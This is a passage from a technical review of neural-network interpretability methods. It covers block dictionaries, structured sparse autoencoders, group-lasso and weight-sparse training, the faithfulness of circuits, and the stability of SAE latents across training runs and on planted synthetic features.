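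The comparison held the number of blocks constant, so a dictionary with blocks of four had four times as many directions and active coefficients as the SAE it was compared with. The bit count includes bits for both, so a larger dictionary doesn't automatically score better. But the largest SAE tested had 32,768 latents with 64 active, whereas some block dictionaries used up to 384 coefficients per activation. An SAE with more active latents might have narrowed the gap. For the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from one to three, so blocks didn't help in some settings. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and consider only the general direction of the effect reliable.

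They also report that the best single block detected an image class better than the best single latent. However, they used the class labels to fit a direction inside each block. A latent has only one direction, so larger blocks had more freedom to fit the labels.

Earlier research on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. Each neuron covers a narrow range of angles, and each SAE latent covers an even narrower one. One Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family of orientations as one connected shape.

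As a synthetic curve rotated through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed path. Fel and colleagues split this path into harmonics, which complete one, two, three or more cycles per rotation of the curve. The first three carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic repeats every half rotation, which could explain why some of the known neurons respond equally to curves that face opposite ways.

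A control experiment showed that the block had not created the higher harmonics. When the researchers passed an input with only the first harmonic through the block, no others appeared. Adding random noise to the input produced only 0.04% in each of the second and third harmonics. The network's own responses to curves contained all three. This is good evidence that the block describes a real pattern in the activations, but it does not establish that the block contains only curves or that later layers use the block as a unit.

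Interventions on robot-control models give mixed evidence on whether blocks are better units than individual latents for changing behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) searched for small sets of blocks or latents that would redirect a robot's predicted reach from one object to another. The table gives the average number of blocks or latents edited. It also gives the edit's effect on new scenes, as a share of the effect of replacing the full activation.

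| What the edit changed | Blocks edited | Effect | Latents edited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Visual appearance | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Location of the target | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Each block had three coordinates, so the block edits changed more numbers in every row, about 6.5 versus 3.5 in the first row. Using blocks left fewer units to inspect, but the SAE latents had comparable or greater control over the predicted action. On DINOv3 and the image-text model CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram likewise found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a causal effect.

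### Do concepts have about three dimensions?

Fel and colleagues conclude that features in DINOv3 have about three dimensions on average. They base this on the stable rank, usually defined as the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank averaged between two and four, even for blocks with room for 16 directions.

Three directions may not be enough to capture a block whose stable rank is three. In the InceptionV1 curve block, each harmonic occupies two directions. If the first harmonic's variance is split evenly between its two, the strongest direction carries about 29% of the total variance and the stable rank is about 3.4. The first three harmonics use six directions and still leave 11% of the variance unexplained, even though the quantity being represented, the angle of the curve, has only one dimension.

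Another measure, the effective rank, gives more weight to the weaker directions. For blocks of 16 directions on DINOv3, the effective rank was 2.7 dimensions (about 17% of the block size) in the group lasso version and about ten dimensions (between 60% and 66%) in the other two versions. The activations were the same in all three, so a difference this large must come from the featurizers.

Fel and colleagues attribute the low figure to the group lasso's shrinkage. A limit on the size of the decoder would produce this effect, and training needs such a limit for the same reason that an SAE's L1 penalty must account for the length of the atoms. In the vanilla version, the squared lengths of a block's directions may add up to at most 1. If a block has one direction, that direction can have length 1, and a contribution of length 1 then incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. If a block uses 16 perpendicular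 directions equally, each can have a length of at most 1/4, so the block's coordinates must be four times as large and the same contribution incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$.

Under such a limit, the group lasso penalises every additional dimension, so the effective rank is likely to be too low. The top-$k$ versions do not penalise additional dimensions, so training can use spare directions for anything that lowers the error, including parts of other features, and the effective rank is likely to be too high.

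In the robot-control study, blocks of 16 directions had a mean stable rank of about 5.3, so the number three depends on the network as well as the measure and the penalty. It also describes blocks, which may hold part of a feature or several features. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a few directions usually carry much of a block's variance. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to be a poor match for language and video, where features may have a hierarchical or temporal structure.

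### Taking the groups from images

If training does not reliably put a feature into one block, researchers can supply information about what belongs together. Two methods take this information from image regions. A group penalty with the wrong groups can do worse than the lasso, so the benefit depends on whether the regions match what the model represents.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, group image patches, not dictionary directions. Their S2AE, short for structured sparse autoencoder, works on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. For each image, a clustering algorithm joins patches that attend to each other and lie close together. Let $s_{gj}$ be the Euclidean length of latent $j$'s activity across the patches of region $g$. With $G$ regions and $N$ latents, training adds two penalties, each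 multiplied by its own strength:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_{gj}\Big)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_{gj} .$$

In these penalties, an active latent counts as 1 whatever its strength. A latent active on eight patches of one region has $s=\sqrt8$ and contributes 8 to the sum in the first penalty, called exclusive sparsity. If the eight patches are split equally between two regions, it contributes $(2+2)^2=16$. Exclusive sparsity therefore pushes each latent to be active in only one region of an image, even if the feature it represents appears in two places, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Under the second penalty, a group lasso, each additional patch in a region where a latent is already active adds less than the one before.

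Liao and colleagues score each latent by how well the patches that activate it overlap with the best-matching region. At layer 15, the average score was 0.516 for an ordinary SAE and 0.594 with the penalty. But these regions come from the same clustering used in training, so the higher score mainly confirms that the penalty worked. They also use the overlap to help choose which example images represent each latent in later tests.

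A separate score uses another model, SigLIP 2, to measure how similar a latent's example images are. For latents that respond to both images and text, this score improved at all four layers tested. For latents that respond only to images, it improved at layer 5 but fell at layers 10, 15 and 20. S2AE also had many more image-only latents, 50% at layer 10 compared with 19% for the ordinary SAE. When both kinds are weighted by their shares, the overall score rises from 0.51 to 0.54 at layer 5 and falls slightly at the other three layers.

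The same shift affects the claim that concepts become more consistent between images and text. At layer 10, among latents that respond to both, the share with matching meanings rose from 32.7% to 36.6%. But the share of latents that respond to both fell from 77% to 48%, so those with matching meanings fell from about 25% to 18% of all interpretable latents.

When the penalties were tested separately, nearly all the gain in overlap came from exclusive sparsity. The group penalty alone left the overlap unchanged at 0.52. The group penalty was meant to increase consistency within regions, but with both penalties, patches in the same region shared fewer latents than in the ordinary SAE (an overlap of 0.153, compared with 0.199).

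Chang and Krutsylo's main method, Guided Group Featurizers, uses hand-drawn outlines of objects. It extends the vanilla block featurizer on DINOv3. For each of 75 object categories, it initialises one block with the strongest directions among patches that show the object. After some ordinary training, it adds two losses. The first rewards a chosen block for reproducing the difference between the average object patch and the average background patch, and the second rewards a block for being more active on the object than on the background.

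The two main scores measure how well the blocks do on new images at what they were trained to do. "Capture" is the share of the object-background difference that one block reconstructs, and "Patch AP" measures how well a block's activity ranks object patches above background patches. With 4,096 blocks, guidance raised capture from 21.4% to 42.8% and Patch AP from 51.7% to 74.8%, while explained variance fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. The scores show that the blocks generalise to new pictures of known categories, but not that the network itself organises its activations by those categories.

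As a stricter test, Chang and Krutsylo guided training with about half of the categories and then looked for the others with a single block each, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The guided blocks found 66.1% of the images containing a withheld object, compared with 57.2% for vanilla blocks and 59.2% for vanilla blocks trained with the object losses but without the special initialisation. When guidance covered every category, the figure was 90.6%. Patch AP on withheld categories was only slightly higher with the initialisation (22.9%) than without it (22.2%). Guidance therefore helps somewhat with categories it didn't cover, but much less than the main scores suggest. The withheld objects could still appear, without labels, in the training images, and the researchers used labels afterwards to choose each block and its cutoff.

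Another evaluation did not depend on the outlines. Language models judged whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning, without being told which method had produced the block. With all categories guided, 93.4% of pairs passed, compared with 59.9% for vanilla blocks. This is good evidence that guidance makes blocks easier to interpret. But a block trained to respond to baseball gloves will look coherent whether or not the network represents gloves as a unit.

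Chang and Krutsylo also tested guidance on the planted curves and surfaces. During training they supplied the true presence and exact contribution of every feature, which is much stronger guidance than object outlines. Recovery rose only slightly, from 0.968 for vanilla blocks to 0.982, on data that follow the model block dictionaries assume.

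## Sparsity penalties on a network's own weights

SAEs and block dictionaries describe a network that has already been trained. A researcher can instead penalise the network's own weights during training, so that the network ends up with few parts. The remaining parts certainly belong to the network, but it is less clear whether they match the variables that produced the data, or whether studying them helps explain networks trained in the ordinary way.

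### Removing inputs and neurons

Setting a single weight to zero cuts one connection, but the network still uses the input as long as any other weight leaving it is nonzero. To drop an input, training has to set all its outgoing weights to zero together, which a group lasso encourages. Let $f$ be the network and $P_{\cdot k}$ the column of first-layer weights that leave input $k$. Training then minimises

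$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_k\|P_{\cdot k}\|_2 .$$

The same penalty can prune hidden neurons. A neuron has no effect if all its outgoing weights are zero. If all its incoming weights are zero, it outputs a constant, which the next layer's offsets can absorb.

Researchers published several versions of this idea in 2016, largely to make networks more compact. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the outgoing weights of each input and hidden neuron, so that one penalty selected both inputs and neurons. *Learning the Number of Neurons in Deep Networks* (2016) grouped each neuron's incoming weights with its offset. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, also penalised image filters, channels and entire layers. They wanted faster networks.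 Scattered zeros gave little or no speedup, even when more than 95% of the weights were zero, because the remaining weights were spread irregularly through memory.

In one of their tests, a network for recognising handwritten digits lost every connection to 40% of its 784 pixels, mostly near the edges, where digits rarely appear. Its hidden layers shrank from 500 and 300 neurons to 294 and 166. Its error fell slightly, from 1.43% to 1.34%, so it evidently did not need those pixels. The low error does not show that all the remaining pixels matter, or that another run would keep neurons with the same roles.

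### How rescaling evades a penalty on one layer

Consider a neuron with incoming weights $u$ and one outgoing weight $\alpha$, which contributes $\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)$ to the output. For any $c>0$,

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)=\frac{\alpha}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,u\cdot x).$$

Suppose the penalty covers only the incoming weights, and both $\|u\|_2$ and $\alpha$ equal 1. Scaling the incoming weights by $c=0.01$ and the outgoing weight by $1/c=100$ cuts the penalty by 99% but leaves the function unchanged. Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without removing any neurons. The SAE loss includes the length of each atom to prevent the same rescaling. In practice, something else usually limits the rescaling, such as a bound on the weights or a penalty on the later layers.

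Weight decay, a squared penalty that engineers routinely apply to all of a network's weights, closes the loophole. For this neuron it adds $\frac{\beta}{2}(\|u\|_2^2+\alpha^2)$ to the loss, where $\beta$ is its strength. After rescaling by $c$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(c^2\|u\|_2^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{c^2}\Big),$$

which is lowest at $c^2=|\alpha|/\|u\|_2$. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\beta\,|\alpha|\,\|u\|_2$. For example, if the incoming weights have length 4 and the outgoing weight is 1, the penalty is $8.5\beta$. Rescaling both to 2 lowers it to $4\beta$, the product of the two lengths times $\beta$.

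With $v=|\alpha|u$, the neuron contributes $\pm\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)$, with the sign of $\alpha$, and its penalty is $\beta\|v\|_2$. At the best scaling, weight decay on both layers is therefore a group lasso penalty with one group per neuron. Unlike a squared penalty in linear regression, weight decay can remove whole neurons here, because a neuron's contribution scales with the product of $|\alpha|$ and $\|u\|_2$. If both equal $t$, the penalty and the contribution are both proportional to $t^2$, so the penalty shrinks only as fast as the contribution.

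Mixing the two kinds of penalty gives a different result. With a group penalty $\lambda\|u\|_2$ on the incoming weights and decay $\frac{\beta}{2}\alpha^2$ on the outgoing one, the best rescaling leaves

$$\tfrac32\,(\lambda^2\beta)^{1/3}\,\big(|\alpha|\,\|u\|_2\big)^{2/3}.$$

This penalty grows more slowly as the neuron's contribution increases, so it shrinks large contributions less than the group lasso does, much like the penalties Huang and colleagues review. The effective penalty therefore depends on how training treats both layers, even if a paper describes only the group term.

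The problem is still nonconvex because of the ReLU. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found an equivalent convex problem for networks with one hidden layer. On $n$ training examples, a neuron is on for some and off for the others, and only a finite number $P$ of on-off patterns is possible. Let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with ones for the examples that are on in pattern $i$. Within one pattern the ReLU is linear, so training becomes

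$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Big\|_2^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big),$$

with linear constraints that make each vector produce its own pattern. The $v_i$ stand for neurons with positive outgoing weights and the $w_i$ for those with negative ones. Pilanci and Ergen prove that this constrained group lasso has the same minimum as the original problem if the network has enough neurons, for which $n+1$ always suffice. Each nonzero group becomes one neuron.

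The list of candidate neurons is now fixed in advance, as in regression, but it can be very long. With 100 examples, there are at most 200 patterns for two inputs but up to about $3\times10^{20}$ for 20 inputs. Many candidates are also nearly identical, because neighbouring patterns differ on a single example, and this kind of correlation makes the group lasso select wrong groups. The best solution may not be unique either. Pilanci and Ergen point out that neurons with vectors $v$ and $2v$ can merge into one with $3v$ without changing the output or the penalty. The equivalence describes the networks that minimise the loss but does not identify a true set of neurons.

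### When the penalty selects the correct inputs

In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho (2020) prove a recovery theorem for a two-stage method of selecting features, by which they mean input variables. The method first fits a network with the group lasso penalty on the weights leaving each input, then fits it again with adaptive penalty weights based on the first fit. As the number of observations grows, the probability that the method selects exactly the relevant inputs tends to 1.

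The theorem assumes that a network of the given architecture produced the outcomes, with Gaussian noise added. The architecture stays fixed as the sample grows, and all weights lie within a known range, which also limits how far they can be rescaled. The activation functions must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. This includes tanh but excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The inputs need a positive, continuous density on a bounded open region. They may be strongly correlated, but none may be categorical or an exact function of the others.

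The proof needs no irrepresentable condition, as is usual with adaptive weights. The harder part is handling the many weight settings that give the same function. For example, reordering the neurons or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron leaves the function unchanged. Instead of identifying the weights, Dinh and Ho show that in every setting that reproduces the true function, the vector of weights leaving each relevant input has at least some fixed positive length, since otherwise the output would not depend on that input. The weights leaving an irrelevant input can all be zero without changing the function, so the penalty pushes them to zero. In the second fit, the penalty on irrelevant inputs grows without limit, while the penalty on relevant ones stays bounded.

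The guarantee may need a great deal of data. The irrelevant weights in the first fit shrink at least as fast as $(\log n/n)^{1/(4(\nu-1))}$, where $\nu$ describes how flat the expected loss is around the perfect settings. If we ignore the logarithm, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data when $\nu=2$ and 4,096 times as much when $\nu=4$. The theorem does not give the value of $\nu$. It also applies to weights that achieve the lowest possible penalised loss, which ordinary training may not reach.

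In simulations, 10 of 50 inputs were relevant and each dataset had 5,000 observations. The two-stage method selected exactly the right inputs in 63 of 100 runs, while the group lasso alone never did. Except in one run where both methods chose a constant model, the group lasso kept every relevant input but failed to remove the irrelevant ones. Dinh and Ho chose the penalties by test error, a practice that tends to leave too many variables in linear models as well. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) also reports that the group lasso keeps unimportant inputs, and replaces it with a penalty that levels off.

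Finding true internal features is harder than selecting inputs. The inputs are fixed, and whether the output depends on one of them is a property of the function, so it is the same for every weight setting that computes the function exactly. The hidden neurons can differ between those settings. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always positive, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ are the same function, but the first network has a neuron for each input and the second has a single neuron for their sum. The weight decay penalty is lower for the merged neuron, $1.41\beta$ instead of $2\beta$, for the same reason that an L1 penalty merges features in an SAE. The merged neuron is a real part of the trained network, but it doesn't separate the two variables that produced the data.

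### Transformers with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied sparsity to individual weights throughout transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Rescaling the weights does not get around a limit on how many are nonzero, because a weight counts as nonzero however small it is. In most parts of the network, they also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

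They hoped that each task would then depend on a small circuit, a set of units and connections that can perform the task alone. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that kept the average loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The units were single neurons, single attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. The algorithm froze every other unit at its average value, a procedure called mean ablation. When sparse models and ordinary, or dense, models performed comparably on general code, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

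The circuit for closing quotes has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts two mistakes, both of which the complete model made. The average should fall too low in a very long nested list, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it too much.

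These examples are cleaner than most of the network because Gao and colleagues chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. Each circuit took about a day to interpret. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, while the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The bracket diagram also omits parts that have another 1,217 connections. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the results do not guarantee success with more capable systems.

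Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, listed the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule describing when the weight matters. A weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a short description.

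### Small circuits can misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues found that a circuit could perform its task with everything else frozen at its mean activation, and that freezing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance. They concede that this method, mean ablation, is not a complete test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs.

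*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one task. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

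Another test shows that a circuit can make correct predictions with the wrong mechanism. Drori pruned the model using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for the first person named. Each sentence had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing a pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it 81% on average. A low loss did not establish that pruning had selected the right units, just as a lasso can predict well using the wrong variables.

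Drori blames the pruning algorithm and does not conclude that sparse training is at fault. The experiments also set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the pronoun task might then have had about 100 units. A commenter on the post recommended removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the units outside the circuit, so that a circuit could not succeed just because the errors from one particular set of removals happened to cancel.

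### Does a clean circuit describe an ordinary network?

Even a faithful circuit describes only the sparse network in which researchers found it, but Gao and colleagues offer three reasons to think that dense networks work similarly. First, sparse and dense models predict the same tokens well or poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. Second, long lists cause errors in dense models of similar ability, as expected from the sparse bracket circuit. Third, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit for another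 task had a weaker effect.

Similar token difficulty is weak evidence, because different mechanisms can perform poorly on the same text. The long-list failure is more informative because it was predicted from the circuit, but any method that averages over the context could fail in the same way. The bridge experiment shows that the sparse model can be used to find a useful direction in the dense one. But as in the three-number example of Lamsiyah and colleagues, an edit can change the output through a route that the unmodified network does not use.

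Comparing the circuits directly is difficult too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one architecture to predict steps in short logical proofs. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer, type of component and role, and compared the ten most important groups. The overlap between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.163, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.155 for random selection. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap exceeded the random average. When Sheng and Fu compared attention heads instead, the overlap was 0.666, but it fell to 0.028 once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Low overlap does not prove that the models use different algorithms, since two models can run the same algorithm in different heads or layers.

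*Sparse Transformer* describes a small language model, trained on children's stories, in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active on any token, though the weights are dense. The researchers trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones. Two layers can therefore compute nearly the same function without having matching neurons, so a clean circuit may describe what a dense network computes even if no neuron in that network corresponds to a part of the circuit.

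Because the model's internal units are known, it also provides a rare test of SAEs on natural language. When an SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0, the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest atom was still only 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. Both methods were meant to recover the neurons' true output directions, so the transcoder did better because it used information about how the layer computes its output.

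A less resource-intensive approach is to look for sparse structure in an existing dense network. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread hope to identify and remove "interference weights", useless connections that arise because features share a limited space. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so that each intermediate unit reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. On models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, this usually gave circuits with fewer connections than a transcoder did at the same overall accuracy, and it used less than 1% as much data.

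This avoids having to train a sparse model, but it brings back the problem of identification. A matrix has many approximate factorisations, and the algorithm searches for a good one but isn't guaranteed to find the best. The result also depends on the coordinates. Rotating a residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate can leave a network's function unchanged, but the algorithm then has a different matrix to factorise and generally finds different units.

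## Retraining, random baselines and false-discovery tests

When researchers have no planted features to check against, they can retrain an SAE and compare the latents, replace some of its trained parts with random ones, or estimate how many of the apparently important latents look important only by chance. Statisticians use similar checks in regression. An SAE can do well on any of these checks and still have the wrong dictionary.

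### Training the same SAE twice

Two SAEs trained on the same activations number their latents differently, so the latents must be paired before they can be compared. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

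By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many unmatched latents had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

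Smaller dictionaries agree more across training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the steps in a model's reasoning. An average of 93.3% of the latents matched across five runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom similar to a given one. About half of the latents recurred in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none. Other kinds of SAE gave different proportions:

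| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. Longer training helped, but even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents appeared in almost no other run.

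The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which removed more firings in total. Switching off the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same subspace. In a synthetic test, they planted 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. As with the pentagon, different combinations of atoms in a plane can produce the same activation. On GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable atoms also fitted another SAE's unstable atoms well. This evidence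 is weaker, because the unstable atoms effectively spanned about 60% of the dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily.

### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. If latents recur across runs, other teams can replicate findings and reuse existing labels. Song and colleagues measure agreement between two runs with the MCC, the average similarity of matched atoms. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

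Song and colleagues' average similarity of 0.80 conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's 42% much less than it seems to. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 70% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.33. Similarity differed greatly between latents, at 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

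The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did best, but their L1 SAEs had many latents that hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. The studies also used different models and training settings, so the ranking probably depends on more than the penalty.

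SAEs also need more data to agree on their latents than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. These figures may be higher than they would be if each SAE had started from different random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper shows as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

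Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary under certain conditions. These include two that more data alone does not guarantee: that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that all dictionaries with that loss are the same apart from the order of their atoms.

### Stability selection and repeated mistakes

In regression, stability selection turns this kind of repetition into a rule for choosing variables. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed it in 2010. The analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs the lasso on each, and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of them, such as 90%. If the lasso selects $q$ of the $p$ variables on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

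$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p} .$$

With 1,000 variables, 20 selections per half and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 0.5.

The bound assumes that the lasso is equally likely to select any irrelevant variable and does at least as well as random guessing. $X_3$, which the lasso wrongly selected over the two true variables, violates both assumptions. Suppose we add 997 independent, irrelevant variables to that example and set the penalty to 0.95. With enough data, the lasso selects $X_3$ alone in practically every half-sample. The bound is then 0.00125 false selections, but the actual number is 1.

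Unlike stability selection, which resamples the data, seed studies keep the data fixed and change the starting point, a change that usually makes no difference to the lasso. Gerasimov and colleagues used a method close to stability selection for SAEs. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. But this procedure would also keep any mistake that lowers the loss, such as the joint latent in Till's example.

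Experiments with planted features confirm that SAEs can agree on the wrong features. Wang and colleagues planted 100 features in 80 dimensions and trained ten ordinary SAEs. The average similarity of matched atoms was 0.57 between SAEs and 0.48 between an SAE and the planted features. Song and colleagues had suggested that agreement between runs is in practice a lower bound on agreement with the truth, but this bound failed for the ordinary SAEs. It held for SAEs whose latents have a fixed order, which had an average similarity of 0.66 between runs and 0.81 with the planted features.

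Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong either. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 planted features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was 0.77. The first average covers 80 pairs, one for each feature, while the second covers all 160 latents, including the spare ones, which had no feature of their own to match.

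Low agreement between runs is therefore a good reason not to treat one run's latents as the model's true set of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends presenting them as one approximate decomposition among several. High agreement removes only that objection. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence across runs does not by itself validate a latent's interpretation.

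### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested ordinary SAEs on data with planted features. They then built a control for SAEs similar to the placebo group in a drug trial, which shows how much patients would have improved without the drug.

The planted data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and an average of 20 active at once. The features were independent, and every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some atom was above 0.8.

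When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found only 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to recover them, and the other SAEs failed because of how they were trained.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common. The frequencies were so skewed that the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of an average activation while missing most of the features.

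TopK also recovered features best when Korznikov and colleagues ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka did worst. Matryoshka SAEs had matched the planted features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests on that benchmark. The two teams used different settings and scores, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's lead is an artefact of simple synthetic data, since it had no comparable advantage on real activations.

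For the comparison on real models, they trained SAEs with three kinds of restriction:

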